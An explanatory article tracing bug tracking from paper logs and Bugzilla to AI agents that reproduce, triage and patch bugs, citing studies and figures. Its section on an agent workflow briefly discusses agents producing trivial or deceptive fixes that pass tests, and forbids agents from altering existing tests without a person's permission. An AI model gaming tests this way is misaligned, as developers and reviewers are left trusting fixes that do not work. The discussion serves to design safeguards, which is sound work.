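# Software bug tracking and patching, from manual triage to AI agents

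## How a bug report becomes a released fix

Bug tracking means recording faults in software and following each one until someone fixes it or decides not to. A bug report describes what went wrong, what the user expected, and how to reproduce the problem. A patch is a proposed change to the code, here usually one meant to fix a bug. Most software projects use roughly the same series of checks to get from a report to a released patch, though in a small project one person may do several of the jobs. A gate is any point in this series where someone can stop a report or a patch.

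For decades people did nearly all of this work, with some help from scripts. AI systems now do parts of it. A coding agent reads a codebase, edits it, runs tools and submits patches. A review agent inspects a patch, then comments on it or approves it.

### One bug, from report to release

Suppose a customer of an online shop types her password and clicks the login button, but the page freezes instead of opening her account page. She writes to the shop's support desk, and a support worker files a bug report.

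He then tries to reproduce the bug, that is, to make it happen on a machine the company controls. His own account logs in without trouble. He asks the customer for details, and her reply the next day shows that she opened her account that week. When he tries a brand-new account, the page freezes every time. If he had given up after the first attempt, the report would have ended with a label such as "cannot reproduce", and the bug would have stayed in the software.

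The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is valid, new and urgent, and who should handle it. The support worker can still stop the report here if another customer has already reported the same freeze, or if the cause is a setting in the customer's browser, in which case he tells her what to change. This report is valid and new, so it goes to a project manager, who decides whether the company will fix the bug. Many real bugs are never fixed because the repair would take more work than the harm justifies. This bug stops every new customer from logging in, so the manager assigns it to a developer.

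The developer looks for the faulty code, a step researchers call localization. Two weeks earlier, a colleague had changed the page so that it loads a customer's saved preferences before moving on. New customers have none, so the server sends back an empty reply and the page waits forever for the preferences. The bug is a regression, a fault that a change introduced into working code.

The developer could patch it in at least two ways. One is to add a time limit, so that after ten seconds the page stops waiting and shows the login form again. An automatic test for freezing would then pass, but the customer still could not reach her account. Researchers call this a plausible patch because it passes the available tests, whether or not it is right. The other way is to make the page treat an empty reply as the standard preferences and let the customer through. If that removes the fault and breaks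 nothing else, it is a correct patch.

The developer submits the patch as a pull request, a page on a platform such as GitHub that holds the proposed change with its discussion and approvals. This triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change. Many projects block any patch that fails. Another developer then reads the code and approves it or sends it back. The review is independent if the reviewer neither wrote the patch nor directed an agent that wrote it. A review's value depends largely on the reviewer's recall, the share of real faults the reviewer finds.

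After approval, someone merges the patch, adding it to the project's shared code. A tester tries the login page with old and new accounts and can return the patch to the developer. The operations staff release it, perhaps to a small share of customers at first, and can withdraw it if errors increase. Finally, the customer tries to log in again, and the report is reopened if she can't.

A fault that passes every gate and is found after the merge is called an escaped defect. The frozen login page was one, because the change that caused it had passed all the same gates two weeks earlier.

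### From notebooks to pull requests

The steps are older than the tools, which changed who could see a report, who decided what to do about it, and who checked the repair.

Early programmers recorded bugs in paper logs, index cards and notebooks, which only colleagues nearby could read. In the 1970s and 1980s companies shipped software on floppy disks with a registration form in the box. A customer with a problem telephoned the company, or mailed the form and the faulty disk back. Support staff typed the steps the customer reported into a text file and passed it to a developer. The company decided what to repair, and its staff tested the repair by hand, often from a checklist, without the customer seeing any of this work.

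GNATS, a bug tracker from 1992, ran on email. According to its manual, from the free-software project GNU, anyone with an email account could submit a problem report, but only authorized people could edit one. Each category of problem had a responsible person, who automatically received new reports and, if the site chose, reminders about neglected ones. Reports moved from "open" to "analyzed" to "feedback" to "closed", with "suspended" as a last resort. The submitter was told about each change of state and the reason for it, and an audit trail recorded who made the change, when and why. Submitters also had a say in verification, because the maintainer could close a report once the submitter had confirmed that the solution worked. Reports were marked confidential by default, which limited what the public could see.

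By contrast, Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system from thousands of software packages, promised in the first version of its Social Contract (1997) to keep its "entire bug-report database open for public view at all times". Its tracker, Debbugs, which Ian Jackson wrote in 1994, also works by email. According to Debian's *Information regarding the bug processing system for package maintainers and bug triagers*, normally only the submitter or the package's maintainer should close a report, and the closing message has to explain how the bug was fixed. A bug counts as fixed only when a package containing the repair enters Debian's archive. The maintainer can also decline a report publicly, with tags such as "wontfix", "unreproducible" or "moreinfo". Reports tagged "moreinfo" expire if the submitter doesn't reply for a few months.

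In 1997 and 1998, team leaders at Netscape, which made one of the leading web browsers of the 1990s, held "bug councils" to choose which bugs to fix. They met about once a week during development, and once or twice a day as a release approached. The project or release manager usually led, and people from development, testing and marketing attended. They went through the open bugs, which the testers had ranked from critical to trivial. The browser division's marketing staff kept a separate list of the ten bugs that customers reported most.

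In about the last two weeks before a test release, the browser team accepted only the most important fixes, because any late change might break something else. A council could therefore reject a good patch. Before the final release, senior executives met with the testing managers, reviewed the counts and trends of open bugs, and argued over whether the product was ready to ship.

Netscape had a forerunner of continuous integration (CI). Its browser engineers rebuilt the whole program daily. When a build broke, a web page showed a red box, and everyone who had submitted code since the last good build got an automatic email. Microsoft also ran daily builds, and a developer who broke one might have to pay a small fine or wear a dunce cap.

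Terry Weissman wrote Bugzilla at Netscape to replace the company's in-house tracker. According to Bugzilla's history, it went public on April 6, 1998, and became open source that August. Commercial trackers at the time were very expensive, according to an early Bugzilla guide, and free software projects quickly adopted the new one. Bug reports were now web pages that people could search, and the software enforced some of the rules for handling them. *A Bug's Life Cycle*, a help page from an early version, lists the permitted moves between states. A new report could start as "unconfirmed", and only users with a particular permission could confirm it. In the scheme Mozilla used for the open-source successor to Netscape's browser, a separate group, the quality assurance (QA) staff, checked "resolved" bugs and either marked them "verified" if they agreed with the resolution or reopened them.

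Three bug trackers from the same decade differed in who made the final decision. In one it was the reporter, in another the maintainer or the reporter, and in the third a professional tester.

The Australian company Atlassian released Jira in 2002. It was one of a generation of web trackers that companies used to manage bugs alongside planned features. Teams now weighed bugs against features when planning the next sprint, a short block of scheduled work, and whoever ranked the queue increasingly decided which bugs to fix. Trackers of this period also began to link each report automatically to the code change that addressed it.

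In the 2010s, GitHub brought the bug report (an "issue"), the patch and the discussion of it together on one site. On a public project, anyone can read them and anyone with an account can propose a patch, but maintainers still decide what to merge. Verification changed more, because continuous integration (CI) tests a patch before anyone has looked at it and shows the result next to the code, so reviewers know whether it passed before they start.

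### A workflow with agents at most steps

In October 2025, a group of software engineering researchers proposed a workflow that uses AI agents in almost every step of this process, and they revised it in 2026. They have built and tested only parts of the system, but their design separates the work of agents from the work of people more explicitly than most projects do.

| Step | What agents do | What people do |
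|---|---|---|
| Report | Question the user in a chat, fill gaps, rewrite unclear passages | The user answers |
| Reproduction | Run the steps in an isolated environment, revise them, try again | Support staff take over after a set number of failures |
| Classification and validity | Estimate type, severity and priority; judge whether the fault is real | Support staff supervise the validity check; a manager reviews priorities |
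| Whether to fix | Nothing | A project manager or team lead decides |
| Assignment | Recommend a developer | The manager or lead reviews the choice; the developer is then responsible |
| Localization and patching | Find the fault and write candidate patches | The assigned developer approves or rejects each patch |
| Verification | Run existing tests and write new ones | A test engineer supervises |
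| Release | Prepare scripts, watch for trouble | Operations staff keep final authority; the user confirms the fix |

For the frozen login page, the time savings would come early. A chatbot would immediately ask the customer what she expected to see and which browser she uses, saving the day spent waiting for an email. Agents would then try to reproduce the freeze, revising the steps after each failure, up to a limit the project sets. If they tried a new account, they would reproduce the freeze within minutes.

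An error in the improved report would carry through the later steps, because the agents there work from that version, although the system keeps the original as well. Suppose a customer reports being locked out, and the rewriting agent records the expected behavior as "the page responds within ten seconds". The patching agent adds a time limit, and the verifying agent writes a test for a response within ten seconds. The test passes, so no agent detects that the customer is still locked out.

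The researchers saw part of this danger. Their verifying agent must look for trivial or deceptive fixes and write new tests for the code that the patch touches, and no agent may delete or alter an existing test without a person's permission. They also warn that errors build up along the chain. If six steps each go right 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent and uncaught, all six go right only about 74 percent of the time.

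Researchers have tested agents on separate parts of this process. One agent system reproduced 30 of 86 crashes in the game Minecraft from users' descriptions. Another checked patches for the text editor Notepad++ by operating the program on screen. It reproduced about 73 percent of 22 crashes, and for those it accepted 87.5 percent of the good patches and caught 77 percent of the bad ones. These systems ran on models from 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on what agents can do now. Nobody has yet reported a trial of the full process on live bug reports.

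The proposal also changes who reviews patches. Under the older arrangement, one developer writes the patch and another reviews it, so at least two people have thought about the code. Under the proposal, the agent writes the patch and the assigned developer does the main human review. That review is not fully independent, because the same developer has been sending the agent back for new attempts. A second reviewer comes in mainly when a developer has written or heavily revised the patch by hand, or when project policy requires one. This default is strange because it gives independent review to patches written by people but not to those written by agents. It does save labor and make clear who is responsible for the patch. A project that also wants independent review can require a second reviewer, though this uses up some of the time the agents saved.

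### Four questions for every gate

A project can have every gate in the table and still release the time-limit patch. A gate is useful only if the person or agent at it can notice a problem and act on it. Four questions help determine whether they can.

A check is more reliable when it uses evidence from outside the patch, because a patch and its description show only what the author took the problem to be. The time-limit patch is tidy code that matches its description, so someone who reads nothing else has little reason to object. The reasons to object come from the customer's own words, a reproduction made before the patch existed, or an attempt to log in with a new account. Tests written by the patching agent are weaker evidence, because they can repeat its misunderstanding. By this measure, the old GNATS rule of asking the person who complained seems rather good.

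For *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009), Aranda and Venolia did fieldwork at Microsoft in 2008 and reconstructed the histories of ten closed bugs by interviewing the people involved. One team held daily triage meetings in which most bugs got a minute of discussion or less. An AI agent isn't short of time in that way, but getting the necessary knowledge is harder. In nine of the ten cases, important details were missing from all the electronic records Aranda and Venolia could find, including emails, meeting requests and specifications, because people had settled those matters in conversation. An agent that reads only the tracker and the code would miss the same details.

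One test of a review gate is whether it can reject a fix and whether it does. Mozilla's testers could reopen a bug, and Netscape's councils did reject fixes. Debian treats bugs at its three highest severity levels as obstacles to a stable release, but its release managers can set such a bug aside. In the agent workflow, the developer can reject any patch, but each rejection starts another round, and after enough rounds the developer has to write the fix by hand. Because rejecting a patch makes more work for the person who rejects it, how often rejections happen matters as well as who has the right to make them. A gate that never rejects anything may simply be receiving excellent patches, and counting the defects that get past it shows whether that is the case.

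In 1992, GNATS had fields for recording who decided how a bug was handled, but such fields help only if people fill them in accurately. Aranda and Venolia found the tracker's record wrong or misleading for seven of the ten bugs they studied and incomplete for all ten. For one bug that a customer had escalated, the record showed 17 events and 8 people, while the full reconstruction found 220 events and 41 people. They also surveyed 110 Microsoft employees about the last bug each had helped to resolve. The listed owner had driven the work in only 34 percent of cases and had nothing to do with it in 11 percent, so anyone who asked the owner why a bug was closed as it was would usually have been asking someone who had not led the work. Where the fix had changed code, 23 percent of the reports had no link to the change. The survey covers one company, and only about 7 percent of the people invited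 replied. Open-source projects may keep fuller records because they discuss more of their work in writing.

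## Writing and reproducing bug reports

A usable bug report lets someone else reproduce the failure. It gives the steps to follow, the expected and actual results, and the conditions, such as the software version and the type of machine. After a crash, it may include a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program stopped. Reports often leave out relevant conditions because the reporter can't tell which ones matter. For example, a customer whose login page freezes has no reason to mention that her account is new, even if the bug affects only new accounts.

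Reproducing the bug is the first real test of a report because following the steps shows whether the software fails, however convincing the report sounds. If it does fail, the developer can repeat the same steps later to check the patch.

Failing to reproduce a bug proves much less than reproducing it, because the bug may not exist or the report may leave out a condition. Goyal and colleagues found that between 12.77 and 24.26 percent of reports were non-reproducible in the four projects they studied. Some of those reports probably described real bugs whose conditions nobody had worked out, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates.

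### What developers need and what reporters supply

In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008) surveyed developers and bug reporters from three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They contacted 872 developers who had each been assigned at least 50 bugs, and 1,354 reporters who had each filed at least 25 reports but had never been assigned a bug. They received 466 responses, 156 from developers and 310 from reporters. After discarding those that contradicted themselves, they kept 130 from developers and 215 from reporters.

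Developers and reporters saw the same list of sixteen items that a report can contain. Developers ticked every item they had used when fixing bugs, then up to three that had helped most. An item's importance is the share of developers who put it in their top three, among those who had used it. Reporters ticked the items they had supplied, chose up to three that were hardest to provide, and named the three they thought developers needed most.

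| Item | Developers who used it and put it in their top three | Reporters who supplied it and found it among the hardest | Reporters who thought developers needed it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 83% | 51% | 78% |
| Stack traces | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Test cases | 51% | 75% | 43% |
| Observed behavior | 33% | 2% | 33% |
| Screenshots | 26% | 8% | 5% |
| Expected behavior | 22% | 3% | 22% |
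| Code examples | 14% | 43% | 9% |

Reporters mostly knew what developers wanted. The two groups' rankings of what matters had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the correlation between what helped developers and what reporters supplied was about zero (−0.035). Telling reporters what to include would therefore help little, except perhaps with screenshots, which they underrated. Tools that collect the information that is hard to provide, for instance by recording the user's actions, look more promising.

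Developers lost the most time to errors in the steps to reproduce and to incomplete information. One wrote that missing information caused worse delays than wrong information. Others admitted to postponing any bug that took an hour or more just to set up. Duplicate reports bothered developers much less.

These reporters were unusually experienced, and fewer than a quarter of the people invited replied, so a typical customer probably does worse. For *The significance of bug report elements*, researchers interviewed 35 developers and surveyed 305, who again ranked crash descriptions, steps or test cases, and stack traces above software versions and code snippets. In *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era*, Torun, Demircan and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that many GitHub reports still lack reproducible steps or environment details, and that large projects use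 report templates inconsistently.

Bettenburg and colleagues also built a tool, CUEZILLA, that scored draft bug reports and suggested additions, such as a screenshot. Its scores exactly matched developers' five-point ratings for 31 to 48 percent of reports and were within one point for more than 80 percent. It relied on surface features like lists, keywords and attachments, so it could detect that a report lacked steps to reproduce the bug, but not whether the steps it included worked.

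The developers ranked expected behavior surprisingly low, probably because a developer who knows the program can usually guess what should have happened. When an agent turns the report into an automated test, somebody has to state the expected behavior explicitly.

### From a report to a failing test

A reproduction test is a short program that repeats the steps in a bug report and checks the result. It should fail while the bug is present and pass after the fix. Few reports include one. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 4 percent for reports in Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs. Writing a test takes time and some idea of the cause, which the person filing the report often lacks.

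One bug report, for example, concerned Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django can attach extra tags to the messages it shows users. The reporter noticed that if the tags were empty text, Django changed them to "None", Python's marker for a missing value, when it stored and reloaded the message. This caused an error in a web page that searched the tags.

*ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that handles such a report in four stages. It first looks for the code involved, in this case the functions that encode and decode messages. It then traces how the program reaches the fault. Next, it reads the project's existing tests to learn how they prepare data and check results. Finally, it writes a test, runs it in an isolated environment, and revises it based on the result.

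The Django test creates a message with empty tags, encodes it, decodes it, and checks that the tags are still an empty piece of text. This check is called an assertion. With the faulty code, the tags come back as "None" and the test fails. The assertion was fairly easy to get right because the report showed both the input and output values.

Automatic reproduction predates such agents. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier tools covered narrow groups of bugs, such as faults in Android apps or in configuration files. LIBRO, from *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022), was one of the first systems to use a language model to reproduce bugs in general. It showed the model a few reports paired with their tests, added the new report, and repeatedly asked for a test. It placed each generated test in the most similar existing test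 file and kept the tests that compiled and failed. It then grouped these tests by how they failed and showed developers one from each group, starting with the largest.

LIBRO reproduced 33 percent of the bugs in Defects4J. When Google's researchers adapted it to 80 bugs from the company's own tracker, the figure fell to 10 percent. Many of its tests didn't build, and LIBRO had no way to correct them.

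Google's BRT Agent could correct its mistakes. It took up to 25 steps, and at each one it chose whether to open a file, search the company's code, edit a test file, run the tests or stop. If a test didn't compile, the agent read the error and tried again. It reproduced 28 percent of the same 80 bugs.

Both figures somewhat overstate the systems' ability. A bug counted as reproduced if any one of 20 attempts succeeded (50 for LIBRO), and the researchers supplied the files that the human fix later changed, which nobody knows when a new report comes in.

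Even so, the tests helped with repair. On 23 bugs that the agent had reproduced, Google's repair agent, Passerine, produced patches that passed the developers' hidden tests for 17 bugs with the generated tests and 13 without them. The researchers had already checked the generated tests against the real fixes, so this gain is the most that such tests could have added.

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier evaluation, supports the same conclusion. It found that Passerine produced a patch that passed the tests for 73 percent of machine-reported bugs and 25.6 percent of human-reported bugs. Machine reports often include a way to reproduce the failure, but they may also describe simpler bugs, so reproduction may not explain the whole gap.

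Later studies report higher success rates than Google's 28 percent, but the figures don't form a single trend because Google's bugs came from a private codebase with its own tools. ReProAgent reproduced 58 percent of the issues in one set of Python reports and 70 percent in another, at an average cost of 14 cents each. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on 340 issues in eight programming languages. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 65 percent overall, with 82.5 percent for Python and 52.5 percent for C++.

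### Tests that expect the wrong thing

The researchers in these studies already had the developers' fix, so they could check that a test passed once the fix was applied. A team with a new bug has no fix yet and can only see that the test fails, either because of the reported bug or possibly because the agent misunderstood what the software should do.

In the study of eight languages, Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one failing test for 89 percent of the issues. For 79 percent, at least one of those tests passed once the researchers applied the real fix. The success rate was only 65 percent because a success also required that no test still failed after the fix. So for about a quarter of the issues, the agent wrote a failing test, but its tests did not all pass after the real fix.

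In the Java library Jackson Databind, the agent reused existing test code that required a particular error message. The issue didn't specify that wording, so the test kept failing after the bug was fixed. Other tests left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. A report about Day.js, a library for handling dates, gave an input date and the correct relative time, but the bug appeared only if the test also set the current time used in the calculation. In Express, a web framework for JavaScript, the agent wrote a working reproduction, then broke it while editing the code to meet the project's style rules.

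Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, sorted 435 unsuccessful tests by cause. Mechanical problems, such as a broken test environment or misuse of a library, accounted for 258 of them. Another 58 had a wrong assertion. One of these, for the astronomy library Astropy, accepted only an empty list, although a list of valid file formats would also have been correct.

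Wrong assertions were the smaller group, but they are harder to notice than a broken environment, which usually leaves an error message about missing files or settings. The researchers retried three of them after adding a sentence to each report about what the assertion should cover, and all three tests then worked. However, they wrote those sentences after seeing what had gone wrong. They also used two small models, so the share of wrong assertions may be different for the strongest agents.

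A test can also pass with the developers' fix and still misjudge other patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue in the web server Caddy, which failed to start when its owner listed several addresses under a setting called "default_bind". An agent's test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one, so it met the usual standard. But the test also required an error message whenever the setting was empty, which the issue didn't ask for, so it rejected a patch that the project's official tests accept. It also didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. The issue didn't mention the order either, so the official tests also check something the reporter didn't ask for.

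The researchers ran agents' tests against 82,579 patches for 619 issues, counting a patch as correct if it passed the official tests. The leading agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 59 percent of the issues. Its tests rejected 89 percent of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50 percent of the correct ones. They reproduced the issue and judged every patch correctly for just 9.21 percent of the issues. That standard is strict, because each issue had more than 130 patches on average and the researchers had removed the easiest issues. The acceptance rate is more worrying in practice, because a team that accepted only patches that passed such tests would discard about half of its correct ones.

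Generating several tests and counting how many a patch passes reduces dependence on any single test. Cheng and colleagues ranked Passerine's patches this way, and in 70 percent of cases the top patch among 20 also passed the developers' own test. But counting doesn't help if every test is based on the same misunderstanding, so it makes sense to put the assertion into plain words and show it to the reporter before anyone writes a patch. The reporter can approve a sentence like "A new customer who logs in sees her account page" in a few seconds, without reading any code.

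### Reports that machines write

Reporters now use AI to find and describe flaws, especially vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. They normally report vulnerabilities privately so that attackers don't learn of them before there is a fix. The maintainers, often a handful of volunteers, therefore have to check each of these reports without help from the public.

Invalid bug reports used to take some effort to write as well as to check. Now anyone can use a language model to produce several pages of confident technical description in a minute or two, and a maintainer may need hours to establish that the flaw doesn't exist.

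In 2019, the curl project, which maintains a program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices, began paying bug bounties, which are rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. It ended them at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit dubious reports in the hope of earning money. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that month that more than 15 percent of submissions had once been real, but fewer than 5 percent were in 2025. People had written many of the invalid reports with AI.

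By the spring, Stenberg said that worthless AI reports had almost stopped and that the project was getting more good security reports than ever, nearly all from people using AI. These reports put the team under heavy load because each one needed attention. It is hard to say how much ending the bounty contributed to this change, because the models were also getting much better at finding real flaws.

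### Checking reports before sending them

In November 2026 GitHub and Microsoft published the results of Codename MDASH, a pilot in which they checked AI findings before any maintainer saw a report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, say that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

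*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes how Microsoft and GitHub prepared bug reports for open-source maintainers. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code and produced the first findings, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then repeatedly checked the remaining findings by hand to confirm that each flaw was real, and worked out a specific fix before writing to the maintainers. The manual checks took an average of about two days per project.

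The filtering moved a great deal of work away from the maintainers. An ImageMagick maintainer who took part said that reading and understanding a security report had usually taken half an hour to an hour, before any repair began. At half an hour each, 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 hours to read, while 99 reports take about 50. The time saved is probably less than this suggests, because maintainers would dismiss some bad findings faster, but still large.

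By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. That is a good result for a short pilot and suggests that the reports were useful. It doesn't show how many real flaws the researchers threw out along with the false ones. All six projects already had support from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so a project with one volunteer might fix fewer. The method also depends on skilled people, and Microsoft, which had a security model to promote, paid for seven of them.

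Checking the reports first does not shorten the work that follows. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and that the hard part is fixing them, which depends on maintainers' limited time.

### More valid reports than repairs

Scanning code for security flaws now takes very little time. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026) reports that two of the foundation's teams ran full security scans of 230 code repositories in three days in August 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Researchers are also using GitHub's private channel for vulnerability reports on a record scale, according to *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026).

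The public record of vulnerabilities shows the same rise. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for open-source maintainers, reports 88,601 new entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalog, from the start of 2026 through October 29, 125.3 percent more than by the same date in 2025. The guide adds that many of these flaws are in open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers assess the reports and write the fixes.

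Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. Most of the new entries are therefore not emergencies, but because the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). About 4 percent of these were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the list.

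Even allowing for that, it is far below the 56 percent that maintainers had fixed in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot. The comparison is loose, since the pilot covered six projects with outside funding and the ledger covers many more. Still, the pilot's maintainers had only 99 reports, and each came with a fix.

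## Sorting, ranking and assigning reports

The Eclipse project, which makes programming tools, at first had one developer triage every report. When that became too much for one person, the project divided the work among the teams responsible for each component of the program. At Mozilla, almost 300 reports a day needed triage in 2005. Quality assurance volunteers did the work because the programmers couldn't keep up.

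*Who Should Fix This Bug?* (Anvik, Hiew and Murphy, 2006) estimated how much time triage takes. Eclipse received 3,426 reports in the first four months of 2005, or about 29 a day. At five minutes each, triaging them would take more than two hours a day. About 35 percent of the reports led to no repair, because the project marked them as invalid, duplicates, impossible to reproduce or bugs it would not fix.

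Researchers have been trying to automate this work for two decades. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers on the subject, the earliest from 2004. Many of the methods learn from a project's old reports and the decisions people made about them, so the quality of those decisions matters a good deal.

### Valid or not

A triager judges whether a report is valid from its title, description, any comments and perhaps the result of an attempt to reproduce the failure. The reporter has usually also picked a category, such as "bug" or "feature request", but that choice is often wrong.

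In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined 7,401 reports that developers had marked as fixed in five open-source Java projects. Herzig read every report and its discussion, looked at the code change if the text was unclear, and sorted the report by the kind of work it had required. Then Just classified the 3,093 reports that seemed mislabeled, without seeing Herzig's answers. They disagreed about 340 and settled those together. The work took 725 hours.

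About a third (33.8 percent) of the reports labeled as bugs did not describe one. About 9 percent were requests to improve something that already worked, 5 percent concerned the documentation, 4 percent were requests for new features, and most of the rest were miscellaneous tasks such as work on tests. Herzig and colleagues suspect that users regard any disappointment as a bug, and many trackers select "bug" by default. A developer who later finds out what was wrong has little reason to change the label.

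Some of these cases are arguable. One report complained that Jackrabbit, a system for storing content, made a database driver use too much memory. The researchers called this a request for improvement because they considered the method wasteful but not defective. A user whose server had run out of memory would probably call it a bug. The 33.8 percent therefore measures disagreement between the trackers' labels and one careful set of rules. It also doesn't cover spam or nonsense, since developers had acted on every report in the sample.

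Current systems give a language model the report and a definition of validity. Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) tried this in *TianoForge* with reports from TianoCore, an open-source project that makes firmware, the code that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Their program, TianoForge, makes all four triage decisions in sequence, from validity to assignment. They tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 75 closed reports from December 2024 to February 2026 and averaged the results over three runs. For the validity decision, the prompt defined an invalid report as spam, a question about usage, a complaint about intended behavior, or a report too vague to investigate. The model was to accept the report if in doubt.

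Four of the 75 reports were invalid. The best setup, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found one of them and wrongly flagged about one valid report. Its accuracy was 94.7 percent, the same as if it had called every report valid. With only four invalid reports, finding one more would have doubled the recall, so the test provides little evidence of how good the model is.

Even the count of four invalid reports is uncertain. The project had labeled only one report as invalid, and the researchers found the other three by checking reports that the models had flagged. They would have counted any other invalid report as valid if every model had missed it.

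### Duplicate or new

People find duplicates by searching the tracker or by remembering an earlier report. Searching works badly when customers describe the same bug in different words, for example if one writes that the login page "hangs" and another that it "never opens my account". Early software for detecting duplicates had a similar weakness because it compared the words in two reports, giving rare words more weight. Newer systems also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

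TianoForge uses both methods to find candidates, ranking the other reports once by shared words and once by embeddings. A report gets a score of 1/(60 + its rank) from each ranking, and the program adds the two scores. A report in tenth place on both lists gets 0.0286, more than the 0.0255 for a report that is first on one list and fiftieth on the other. The language model then reads the top five reports and decides whether any of them has the same root cause as the new one.

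That standard is right in principle but hard to apply, because nobody knows the root cause of a new bug yet. Two customers can describe the same frozen page in nearly the same words and have different bugs. If someone merges their reports by mistake, a developer may fix one bug and close both reports. Missing a duplicate is usually less harmful, since at worst two developers investigate the same fault for a while. TianoForge sensibly prompts the model to treat a report as new when in doubt.

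The project had not labeled any of the 75 reports as duplicates. Siavash and colleagues checked the models' suggestions and found two duplicate pairs that the maintainers had missed. In the final scoring, most models found one of the two pairs, and three of them did so without a false alarm. When the researchers added examples of confirmed duplicates from the project's old Bugzilla tracker, most models raised more false alarms.

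### How urgent

Many trackers record both severity, which is how much harm a bug does, and priority, which is how soon the project should fix it. In Bugzilla, the reporter selects the initial values and staff can change them later. Software usually predicts these ratings from the report's text. Zhao and colleagues mention recent systems that also use sentiment analysis, which estimates the writer's emotions. This may help because a reporter who has lost a week's work may well sound upset, but it could also rank angry people's reports above polite reports of worse problems.

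TianoForge sorts reports into three priority levels. Crashes and corrupted data are high, faults with a workaround are medium, and cosmetic defects are low. The prompt also contains rules specific to the project. For example, the priority of a security fix depends on whether an attacker could exploit the flaw under the project's assumptions about attacks, so it is not automatically high.

The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with the project's label for 67 percent of the reports. Labeling every report "medium" would have been right for 43 percent. The researchers suspect that the maintainers also used information the model didn't have, such as who had filed the report or which deadline was close. Giving the models extra examples from the old Bugzilla tracker made nine of the ten less accurate, and GPT-5.4 mini fell to 54 percent. Apparently the project had changed what it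 counted as "high" since leaving Bugzilla.

A project may never fix a bug, even after giving it a priority. In 2010, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues examined what affects whether bugs get fixed in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, studying bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveying 358 Microsoft employees. Bugs were more likely to get fixed if the people who reported them had better reputations, or if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near each other.

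Two equally harmful bugs could have different chances of repair because of who found them. Some of this difference is reasonable, because someone with a good reputation probably writes clearer reports, and a developer can walk over to a nearby colleague with a question. But neither the reporter's reputation nor their distance from the developer indicates how much harm a bug does.

### Whose job

To assign a report, a triager has to know who understands the faulty code, who is overloaded and who is on vacation. Only the first is likely to be visible in old bug reports, so Anvik and colleagues wanted their software to suggest a name and leave the choice to the triager.

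They represented each report by how often each word appeared in its title and description, leaving out very common words. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, with developers' names as the categories. The training data were 8,655 reports from Eclipse and 9,752 from the web browser Firefox. The "assigned to" field was unreliable, so they wrote rules for each project to work out who had handled each report. In Firefox, for example, they credited whoever had submitted the last approved patch.

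The program's first suggestion was appropriate for 57 percent of 170 Eclipse reports and 64 percent of 22 Firefox reports. A suggestion counted as appropriate if the developer belonged to a group who might have had the expertise to fix the bug. This was a generous standard, since these groups averaged 10 people for Eclipse and 30 for Firefox. When the researchers trained a separate classifier for each component, the Eclipse figure rose to 86 percent, but the Firefox figure did not improve.

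On gcc, a widely used compiler, the classifier scored only 6 percent. One developer had handled 1,394 of the reports and the next most active only 160, so the classifier kept favoring the first. Removing that developer's reports from the training data raised the figure to 30 percent. The researchers also had trouble matching names in the code history to names in the tracker, which probably made the result look worse than it was.

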